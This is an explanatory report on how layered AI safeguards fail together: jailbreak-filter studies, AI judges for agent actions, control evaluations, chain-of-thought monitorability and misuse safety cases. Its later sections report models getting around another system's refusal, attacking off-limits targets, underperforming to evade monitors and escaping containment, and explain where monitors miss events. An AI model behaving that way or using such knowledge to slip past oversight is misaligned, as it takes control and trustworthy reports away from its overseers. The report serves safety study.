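To measure failures on shared inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight searches on Vicuna, seven against single layers and one against the bare model. They then tried all 800 prompts on every layer. The filter for unlikely text and the early probe blocked none of them, so with either layer the user received the bare model's answer. The two layers therefore failed on exactly the same prompts, and their correlation was 1.000. When failures were counted by goal instead of by prompt, the correlation was 0.582.

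Neither of the two layers did anything, so the 1.000 does not show that they had the same blind spot. Four of the seven layers changed the outcome on few or none of the 800 prompts.

A layer with a high block rate can still add little protection. On Llama 2, the probe midway through the network blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet the final outcomes had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the bare model. Nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. A tester has to run the same prompts with the layer switched off to find out whether it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed.

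### Attacks on the assembled stack

Last, Alotaibi and Ahmed put the layers together and attacked the whole stack. They compared the result with the share of goals on which every layer had failed when attacked separately, which is the best estimate available without assembling the stack. The table gives both for Vicuna, along with the result of multiplying the separate rates:

| Stack | Product of the separate rates | Every layer failed separately | Assembled stack failed | Best single layer failed |
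|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two text filters | 53% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Six layers, no guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven layers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The second text filter added no measurable protection, and neither did the weaker layer in the three other pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled. Using all six layers together lowered the attack success rate to 57%, from 65% with the best single layer, but the estimate from attacking the layers separately was 47%. With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded to distinguish the last three columns.

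The product is so inaccurate partly because each separate rate is for the model with one layer added. All six rates therefore include Vicuna's own refusals, and multiplying them counts those refusals six times. If we count the bare model's 74% once and multiply only by the further reduction from each layer, the estimate for six layers is about 62%, much closer to the measured 57%. Most of these layers barely reduced the attack's success, so the closer match provides little evidence about whether effective layers fail independently.

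Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to layers that interact once assembled. Chance differences between attack runs could explain much of it, because a search that reaches a goal in one run may miss it in the next. If two runs against the model without safeguards each succeed on 74% of goals, with a correlation of 0.620, both succeed on only about 67%. Counting only the goals reached in both runs therefore appears to cut the success rate by seven percentage points, even though there is no safeguard. The estimates for the four assembled pairs fell short by a similar amount, seven to nine points.

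An estimate from separate attacks is too optimistic in either case, because it treats a goal as safe if any one search happened to fail. The error was proportionally larger on Llama 2, where the estimated failure rate for six layers was 1.3% but the assembled stack failed in 6.3% of attempts. The best single layer had failed in 5.3%. All seven layers together stopped all 300 attempts, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1% for that attacker.

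Combining separate measurements also underestimated false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When the layers were tested separately on Vicuna, 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one layer, but the assembled stack refused 83%. That is slightly more than the 81% expected if the layers' refusals had been independent, even though the layers often refused the same prompts in the separate tests.

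The stack refused 23 harmless prompts that no layer had refused alone. The result was the same in all three runs, so chance doesn't explain it. Two of the layers change the instructions or the prompt that the model sees, so the probes read activations that those changes have already altered. On a separate sample of harmless prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400. Its 2.3% failure rate against attacks therefore came from a system that few people could use.

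### Rules and AI judges for agent actions

Yang tested layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as running a command on a server. One layer was a set of hand-written rules that match patterns in the text. The other four were general-purpose chat models acting as judges, three from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI. Each layer examined the same 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. No attacker adapted the actions to the layers.

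The miss rates below count an action as caught if a layer blocks it or refers it to a human:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Opus and Sonnet judges | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Haiku judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

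The product rule was wrong by a factor of nearly five for the two pairs of judges, but about right when the rules were paired with a judge. Of the 59 dangerous actions that got past the Opus judge, about half also got past the Haiku judge, but the rules stopped 52.

Pairing judges from different companies was little better than pairing judges from the same company. Yang also tested a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections of actions. Its tendency to miss the same actions as the American models was about as strong as that tendency among the Claude judges.

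### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". It answers the question of how many independent layers of the same average quality would give the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

The geometric mean of the Haiku and Opus judges' failure rates (the square root of their product) is 10.5%. Raising 0.105 to the power 1.32 gives 0.052, the rate at which both fail, so the pair is worth 1.32 layers. Two independent layers would be worth 2, and the rules and the Opus judge together are worth 2.06.

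Two layers that fail together as much as possible can score above 1 if their miss rates differ. For example, if one misses 1% of cases, the other misses 50%, and the second catches nothing that the first misses, their joint miss rate is 1% and they score 1.74. Yang therefore reports a floor for each pair, which is the score it would have under complete overlap. The floors are needed to interpret the results for a second set of rules in the study, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own. Paired with the judges, it scored 1.91 to 1.97, close to the score for independent layers, but the floors for those pairs were already 1.83 to 1.88.

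The score also doesn't measure how good the layers are. One of the three collections dealt with cloud services, identity systems and automated software builds, which the rules did not cover. The rule layer missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in that collection, compared with about 6% in the other two. Even if such a layer fails independently of a judge, it lets through about half of the dangerous actions the judge misses.

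Yang tried to fix this by adding a pack of rules for cloud systems. The pack cut the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but the judges already caught every additional case it flagged, so the joint miss rates didn't change. The rules' failures became more correlated with the judges' failures because the pack had removed only the easier misses. A developer who tracked only the rule layer's recall would have seen an improvement, even though the stack as a whole was no safer.

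### Counting referrals to humans

The judges and the rules could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The study had no human reviewers, so Yang scored every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once counting them as misses.

How referrals were scored mattered most for the OpenAI judge, which referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. With referrals counted as catches, it added 21 catches to those of the three Claude judges, and eight of the 21 were referrals. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the scoring. With referrals counted as misses, any two of the four judges were worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth between 1.86 and 2.09.

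The right score depends on how well people review the referrals. Counting each referral as a catch is reasonable if a person reviews it promptly and nearly always decides correctly, but it overstates the system's reliability if nobody reviews referrals or reviewers approve most of them. An accurate score for a deployed system would use the measured share of dangerous referrals that reviewers stop.

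### Why independence remains unproven

The close match for the rules and the Opus judge is based on seven joint misses. Yang had decided in advance to call the rules and a judge independent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the odds ratio lay between 0.5 and 2. This ratio divides the odds that the judge misses an action when the rules missed it by the odds that the judge misses it when the rules caught it, so independence gives a ratio of 1.

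When referrals were counted as catches, no pair passed the test. The rules and the OpenAI judge missed only two actions together, and the interval for their ratio ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. Yang concludes that the study detected no dependence but did not establish independence.

The match also depends on pooling the three collections. Of the rule layer's 75 misses, 46 came from the unfamiliar collection, where the Opus judge missed only one action, so the two layers look complementary across the whole set. However, their misses tended to coincide in two of the collections, and in the third they never missed the same action. The pooled odds ratio was 0.86, and adjusting for collection raised it to 2.18. If the layers had failed independently within each collection, they would have missed about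 four actions together, but they missed seven. The difference could easily be chance, but an attacker who sticks to one kind of action would face the dependence within a collection rather than the pooled figure.

A further test used 598 risky commands from another research team, and every layer missed most of them. Pairs made up of the rules and a judge scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, though their misses still overlapped less than those of two judges.

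Yang's second, looser test for independence required a correlation below 0.30. All four rule pairs passed, but so did two judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected the test. The threshold came from the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which Yang cites under a different title and with two more authors. Yang reports that the correlations in that version ranged from 0.30 to 0.75, while those in the current version range from 0.488 to 0.646 without the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that an earlier version let separate searches share random numbers, which could make two ineffective layers look more alike than they were. The old range should therefore not count as independent confirmation of Yang's results.

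### Errors that language models share

Research has found that language models also tend to err together on ordinary evaluation tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

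The 60% measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. A safeguard that only decides between "harmful" and "harmless" can miss an attack only by answering "harmless", so two such safeguards that both miss an attack always agree.

Two studies of AI judges come closer to measuring how often safeguards fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 language-reasoning questions to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

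Kohli's title refers to the effective sample size, which measures how much independent information correlated votes contain. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which gives 2.18 for this panel. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding judges could not raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

Effective sample size describes the average of many votes, while the number of multiplication-equivalent layers describes the rarer event that every layer misses. Two layers whose failures have a correlation of 0.43 count as 1.40 effective votes, however often they fail. They count as 1.32 multiplication-equivalent layers if each misses 10.5% of cases, but only 1.18 if each misses 1%. A developer who took the number of effective votes as the number of independent layers would overestimate the reliability of a stack of safeguards that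 rarely miss.

The most recent models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The errors of five older and smaller open models, given the same instructions, had a correlation of 0.20, but those models were right far less often.

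On 300 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses, the three frontier models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. This result is the more relevant of the two to safeguards, and it suggests that high accuracy doesn't explain why these models err together.

Frontier and open models shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07 on the first set of comparisons. Their unequal error rates limit the possible correlation to about 0.5, which explains part of the difference from 0.56, but 0.07 is still far below that limit. Adding five open models to six frontier models raised the effective sample size from 1.88 to 3.83, but didn't always produce the best decisions. On the first set, the three frontier models from different companies reached 93.3% by majority vote, and the mixed group of eleven reached 91.5%.

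When any layer in a stack can block a request, a weak layer can't overrule another layer's block, whereas weak judges in a vote can outvote good ones. Mixing should therefore help more against attacks in a stack than in a vote, although the weak layer also blocks additional harmless requests.

These studies disagree about how much of the shared error comes from hard cases. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed on each question, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall from independent voting. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by the bare model's failures and found that it explained 71% of the correlation. Yang measured it by the failures of the other layers and found that it explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used to measure difficulty and how referrals were counted.

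Different definitions of difficulty explain at least some of the disagreement. If all models share a blind spot, a measure based on models' failures will count that shared flaw as difficulty, while one based on human disagreement won't. The percentages therefore can't show whether a developer should look for a common flaw or accept that some cases are hard for any safeguard.

### From test stacks to frontier systems

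The correlations from Alotaibi and Ahmed's study should not be used in a calculation for Fable 5 or Astra. The models were small and old, the attacks were single messages, and most of the layers stopped almost nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that none of their results establishes what happens at frontier scale or on companies' own stacks. Even within the study, changing the attacker or the protected model changed the results.

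The failure of an academic probe doesn't predict that a much more heavily developed one will fail. On Vicuna, the probe midway through the network blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the prompts that the search had adapted to it. Anthropic's latest classifier system also reads internal activations, but it combines them with a trained classifier, and red-teamers found no full universal jailbreak in it.

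The finding about judges probably carries over better, because it appears in current models from several companies and on several tasks. It is also consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, which imply a correlation of about 0.39 between the monitor's checks on prompts and its checks on outputs in biology. But Yang tested general-purpose models, as did Hossain and colleagues, whereas developers train their safety classifiers on purpose-made examples of misuse. That training could remove shared blind spots, or create new ones if every layer learns from the same examples.

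Yang's results also suggest that the pattern of dependence is more stable than the miss rates. During the study, Anthropic's service used a different model version from the one requested for 50 of the Opus judge's 112 batches. Yang repeated the tests with fixed versions. The Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 with one version to 21 with another, but pairs of judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers with referrals counted as misses, and the rules combined with a judge were still worth 1.88 to 2.18.

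The finding that the rules failed almost independently is the least safe result to apply to a frontier model's layered safeguards, because nobody in that experiment was trying to defeat both layers. *STACK* (McKenzie et al., 2025) showed that attackers can defeat a layered safeguard pipeline one stage at a time.

Strong safeguards also make the measurement harder. On Llama 2, where attacks on the bare model succeeded only about 15% of the time, Alotaibi and Ahmed's three baseline correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which are too far apart to serve as a baseline. With only two runs, they would have had just the 0.504 and concluded that no pair of layers had a higher correlation.

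The same difficulty would affect a developer with two good classifiers. If each misses 1% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.2, both will miss the same 0.21% of attacks, as in the earlier example. A test on 1,000 attacks would still find no joint misses about 12% of the time, and the developer might take that result as evidence of independence. Testing about 1,400 attacks would reduce that chance to 5%. A frontier developer could run a fixed test of that size, but it would measure dependence only on the attacks in the test.

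## Safety scores and risk reports for misaligned behaviour

To estimate the risk of harm from the model itself, a developer needs two quantities: how often the model attempts something harmful, and how often the safeguards miss an attempt. Their product is the rate at which harmful actions get through, if the miss rate was measured on the kind of attempt the model would really make. Developers mostly estimate the first quantity by observing a model that nobody has told to misbehave. They estimate the second by telling a model to misbehave and checking whether the safeguards detect it.

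### What a safety score counts

A control evaluation tests safeguards against a model that is trying to get past them. Testers give the model ordinary work in a simulated setting, along with an instruction to do something harmful, while the safeguards are running. The safety score is the share of runs without an undetected harmful action. If six of 200 runs end with an undetected harmful action, the score is 97%.

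The safeguards run together, so the score reflects any dependence between them, as a bounty's result does. But the score also counts runs in which the attacker made no attempt. If the attacker made an attempt in only 20 of the 200 runs and six got through, the score would be 97% even though the safeguards missed 30% of attempts.

The score applies to one arrangement of safeguards and one test attacker. It can change if the developer moves the alarm threshold, gives reviewers more alarms than they can read, or chooses different tasks. A more capable model might also do far better against the same safeguards, so a developer who quotes last year's score for this year's model assumes that the new model is no better at attacking.

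The model playing the attacker might also deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. If a model did this on its own initiative while playing the attacker, the safety score would rise, and the testers would mistakenly attribute the increase to the safeguards.

### Caught incidents and missed ones

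Figures from real use don't depend on an artificial attacker, but they count only the events that monitoring caught. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card puts events such as working around permission checks at less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A detected rate of 0.01% is 100 events in a million completions, which could mean about 111 actual events if monitoring catches 90% of them, or 1,000 if it catches 10%.

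If every flag is correct, the number of missed events is:

missed = caught × (1 − recall) / recall

Calculating the monitor's recall requires a set of harmful events identified without relying on the monitor, so the percentage alone is not enough. A monitor that missed more harmful events would also have produced a lower, more reassuring percentage.

Anthropic's judgement that the events served the user's task also covers only the events it caught. A model pursuing its own goal would have more reason to hide its actions, so such cases could make up a smaller share of the caught events than of all events. The figure is still useful as a minimum, and a sharp rise under the same monitoring would be a warning.

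Checking a random sample of the activity that a monitor passed can reveal what it missed. OpenAI describes its internal monitoring in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Lightweight probes read the model's activations, an AI reviewer examines what the probes flag, an investigative agent looks into what the reviewer flags, and a further automated investigation may follow before a person responds. In this cascade, a later stage normally can't recover what an earlier one dropped. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag.

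Suppose the later stages confirm 400 bad cases among the flagged activity and five more in the 5% sample of unflagged activity. Five in the sample suggests about 100 in all the unflagged activity, so the probes caught roughly 400 of 500, a recall of 80%. This estimate includes only misses that a later stage recognises. If the probes and the reviewer miss the same kinds of cases, those cases appear in neither count, and the estimate overstates the probes' recall.

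Frontier training runs and OpenAI's internal coding traffic go directly to the reviewer, without probes, so the 5% sample cannot reveal misses in that traffic. OpenAI also audits internal traffic, red-teams the monitors and tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. These methods can find cases that every automated stage missed, if the auditors or attackers know what to look for.

OpenAI has also published detection times. When it replayed one recorded escape from an isolated environment with its current monitors running, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape. In a real case in September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, gives these figures and notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody had published an independent validation. Both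 times come from escapes that the monitors detected, so they don't show what share of escapes the monitors miss.

### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment and treats monitoring as a further layer. It reports that monitors are substantially worse at detecting misbehaviour from Astra's chain of thought than from that of earlier models. OpenAI says it was still confident in releasing Astra because the model stayed within its limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did in alignment tests.

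The argument's largest set of numbers comes from a simulation of internal use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the final turn of each conversation, then had Astra and Sol each produce a new one with simulated tools. A monitor graded the results for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

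Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the models were equally likely to be flagged, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. But Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so the improvement was not uniform.

Part of the difference could be explained by the monitor having lower recall on Astra than on Sol. OpenAI judged misalignment in this simulation from the chain of thought, and it found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. Suppose the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe actions. It would then have flagged 73 and missed about 18. If its recall on Astra were 65%, it would have flagged 34 and also missed about 18. If its recall on Astra were 37%, the two models would have committed about the same number of severe actions in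 total. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of these is closest, because the flag counts come without the monitor's recall on either model for these tasks.

Other tests suggest the improvement is real, because OpenAI could score them by what the models did. In one, a second AI system had just refused a command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the work environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have learned them directly. In a cybersecurity test, OpenAI planted a target that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

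OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures in such tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere, and a result from the UK's AI Security Institute supports this. The institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks where the internet seemed reachable. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Changing the wording reduced the rate about 30-fold, so neither figure measures Astra's general tendency to overstep restrictions.

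Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore compared the models again on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That check is reasonable, but it can exclude only suspicion that appears in the written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found stated awareness of being tested in 50.6% of its Astra samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

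Earlier in the year, limited internal use of a long-running OpenAI model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on the failures it had seen. These would catch a repeat, but the episode gives no estimate of how many other kinds of failure remain.

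The case for Astra also depends on a comparison with Sol. If the whole case is right, Astra is safer than Sol, which supports release only to the extent that Sol was safe enough. Astra could also be safer on average without being safer in the cases that matter most, since a model might make fewer careless mistakes and still be harder to catch when it misbehaves deliberately.

### When reasoning becomes harder to read

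Several of OpenAI's safeguards use the chain of thought. The live monitor reads it, and so did the monitor that graded the simulated coding tasks. OpenAI and Apollo use it to judge whether a model suspects a test, and OpenAI's investigators can examine it after an alarm. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the result is a common-cause failure, because live detection gets worse and so does the pre-release evidence the developer would have used to see that live detection needed strengthening.

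OpenAI measured the effect by comparing three kinds of monitor. One reads only the model's reasoning, another reads only its actions and outputs, and the third, which OpenAI uses in production, reads everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding significantly lower monitorability for the third kind too, at most output lengths. Adding the actions therefore did not fully make up for the information lost from the reasoning.

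The damage to monitoring is greatest for subtle misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions would be incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the model's reasoning. But if a model deliberately does poor work on safety research, its actions may look like an honest failure, and its reasoning may be the only evidence of intent. Containment doesn't depend on the reasoning, but it also offers little protection in such cases, because the model has permission to do the task.

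OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text, so it infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour the model can carry out without written reasoning. However, Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessors could, so more misbehaviour falls within that limit.

The cause of Astra's increased control over its own chain of thought is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a new, more efficient architecture in which part of its reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues criticised the original report, by The Information, for causing undue alarm. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture doesn't account for the increased control. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards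 a model for good results, and that it increased with the model's ability to work without written reasoning.

Training can also accidentally make a model's reasoning harder to read. If the program that scores a model's work has access to the model's reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened in some training of recent models. Redwood Research, in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence, which made OpenAI less concerned about those incidents. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind.

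If a scoring error caused the loss, a developer can correct it and restore several safeguards together, but a loss caused by greater capability will probably continue in the next model. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like this one would significantly reduce its confidence in its current monitoring, and it is looking for alternatives that don't depend on the chain of thought. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* praises these statements but argues that OpenAI still plays down the size of the loss.

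### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Alignment training can also have shared weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) asked which conditions could cause several alignment techniques to fail together.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques as examples of four influential approaches:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
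- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains and predicts but does not act.
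- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and the combined work trains a stronger AI.

They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judged from published research and their own reasoning whether each technique was vulnerable to each one. In the table, "emergent misalignment" means that training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave broadly. The last column covers models that behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

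| Technique | Too costly for developers to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging work no easier than doing it | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
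| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The techniques are vulnerable in 27 of the table's 49 cells. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three are also the cheap techniques that fit the way companies already train models. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk, because the same conditions could defeat all three. They suggest more work on combining debate with representation engineering, since debate could expose early deception and representation engineering withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. The pair shares only one weakness in the table, dangerous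 generalisation, which affects every technique except Scientist AI.

Some of the judgements differ between the paper's table and its text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the discussion says it may be prone to both. Dung and Mai call extreme capability a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark it unclear in the table. Iterated amplification and representation engineering have two weaknesses each in the table, but if the discussion is right about deception and collusion, iterated amplification has four and looks worse.

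A "yes" means only that the chance of failure under that condition is not negligible. The table doesn't give that chance, or the probability that the condition arises, so nobody can calculate a correlation from it. Suppose a condition arises in 10% of cases, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and in no others, so each fails 5% of the time overall. Both fail together 2.5% of the time if their failures are independent once the condition is present, 5% if they fail on exactly the same cases, and 0% if they never fail on the same case. The table would show "yes" for both techniques in all three situations.

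Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and their lists incomplete. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, so their table covers only the part of a developer's defences that OpenAI calls the primary lever. The table gives a reason not to count human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training as three separate layers, and it is most useful as a list of shared causes of failure to test for.

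### From evidence to a verdict

A risk report or an alignment safety case has to turn these kinds of evidence into a verdict, such as "low" risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In its 2024 sketches of such arguments, Anthropic said the conclusion should ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and said a full case would need far more detailed quantitative assessments than the sketches contained.

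In September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

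OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit their tests, attacking its own isolated environments to find gaps, and running live monitors with high recall that can pause a run and alert a person. Nobody can check whether a monitor meets the "high recall" recommendation until the developer sets a minimum recall and a set of cases to measure it on.

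Two of the recommendations would make safeguards less likely to fail together, although neither measures that risk. The first is to hide a model's reasoning from automated graders, which removes one way for training to weaken every monitor that reads that reasoning. The second is to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would prevent a model that escaped containment from also erasing the evidence investigators need. The July 2026 Hugging Face incident is evidence that layers can fail together, because containment failed during evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

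By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its process. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes four layers of protection and says that at each stage it evaluates "whether the combined protections are sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI is right to evaluate the combination rather than each layer alone. But two reviewers could accept all the same evidence and still disagree about whether the protections are "sufficient", unless the company states what rate of undetected harm it would accept.

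During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. After release, the model has wider access, and alignment and system-level controls matter more. A joint miss rate measured in a sealed training environment would therefore not apply to the same model on a customer's computer, which lacks that isolation.

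## From failure rates to expected harm

A joint miss rate describes a single attempt, but harm depends on how many attempts people make and what a success allows them to do. In the earlier three-layer example, the joint miss rate was 0.1% if the layers failed independently and 1.1% if they shared a common cause of failure. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate (1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>) and a 67% chance at the higher one.

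One attacker's attempts are usually related, which changes the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose the common cause is a technique that always works, that one attacker in 100 knows it, and that the other 99 succeed in 0.1% of attempts. The average miss rate is still 1.1%, but the chance that a given attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts falls from 67% to 10.4%.

The same relation between attempts makes it far more likely that one attacker succeeds many times. Suppose causing harm takes ten forbidden answers. If each attempt independently had a 1.1% chance of success, fewer than one attacker in a million would get ten answers from 100 attempts. With the shared technique, one attacker in 100 would get every answer they asked for. A developer would therefore prefer related attempts if the main worry is a single leaked answer, but independent ones if it is a long project that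 needs many answers.

Bans work much better against guessing than against a known technique. Banning each attacker after ten attempts cuts the chance of a success from 67% to 10.5% if attempts are independent, and from 10.4% to 2.0% if they are correlated. Stricter bans could not bring the second figure below 1%, because attackers who already know a working technique succeed on the first try. Bans stop those attackers only if monitoring later detects what they did.

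Patches limit how long a technique works. Suppose a new universal jailbreak appears, on average, 100 days after the developer patches the last one. If each patch takes five days, attackers have a working technique about 5% of the time, and none lasts long enough for a project that needs a month of steady help. If each patch takes 50 days, attackers have a working technique a third of the time, and each lasts long enough for the project. The miss rate per request could be the same in both cases.

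### A misuse safety case, step by step

A developer can argue that its model is safe from misuse because the model lacks dangerous capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this an inability safety case. Once the model has those capabilities, the developer has to base its case on safeguards instead.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that its assistant's added expected harm per year, which it could measure in deaths or money, is below some threshold.

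Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after each hour of work. Answers are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. This produces an effort curve for each red-teamer, which contains more information than a success rate. A bounty could supply these curves if it recorded hours and partial successes.

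During this test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account but lets them keep using it, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. For each account they would have lost, it adds the time needed to get a new one to their totals. A second red team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the red team can't use.

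Next, experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year and how long they persist. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The yearly risk is then:

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The average is over the times attackers are willing to spend.

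Safeguards affect the estimate by changing *p*(*t*). If an attacker using the unguarded model would have a 2% chance of success after 10 weeks, and evading the safeguards adds 20 weeks, the attacker reaches 2% after 30 weeks. The number of attempts stays fixed, so the estimate doesn't account for people who never start because of the safeguards. It includes deterrence only as attackers who run out of patience before they get enough help.

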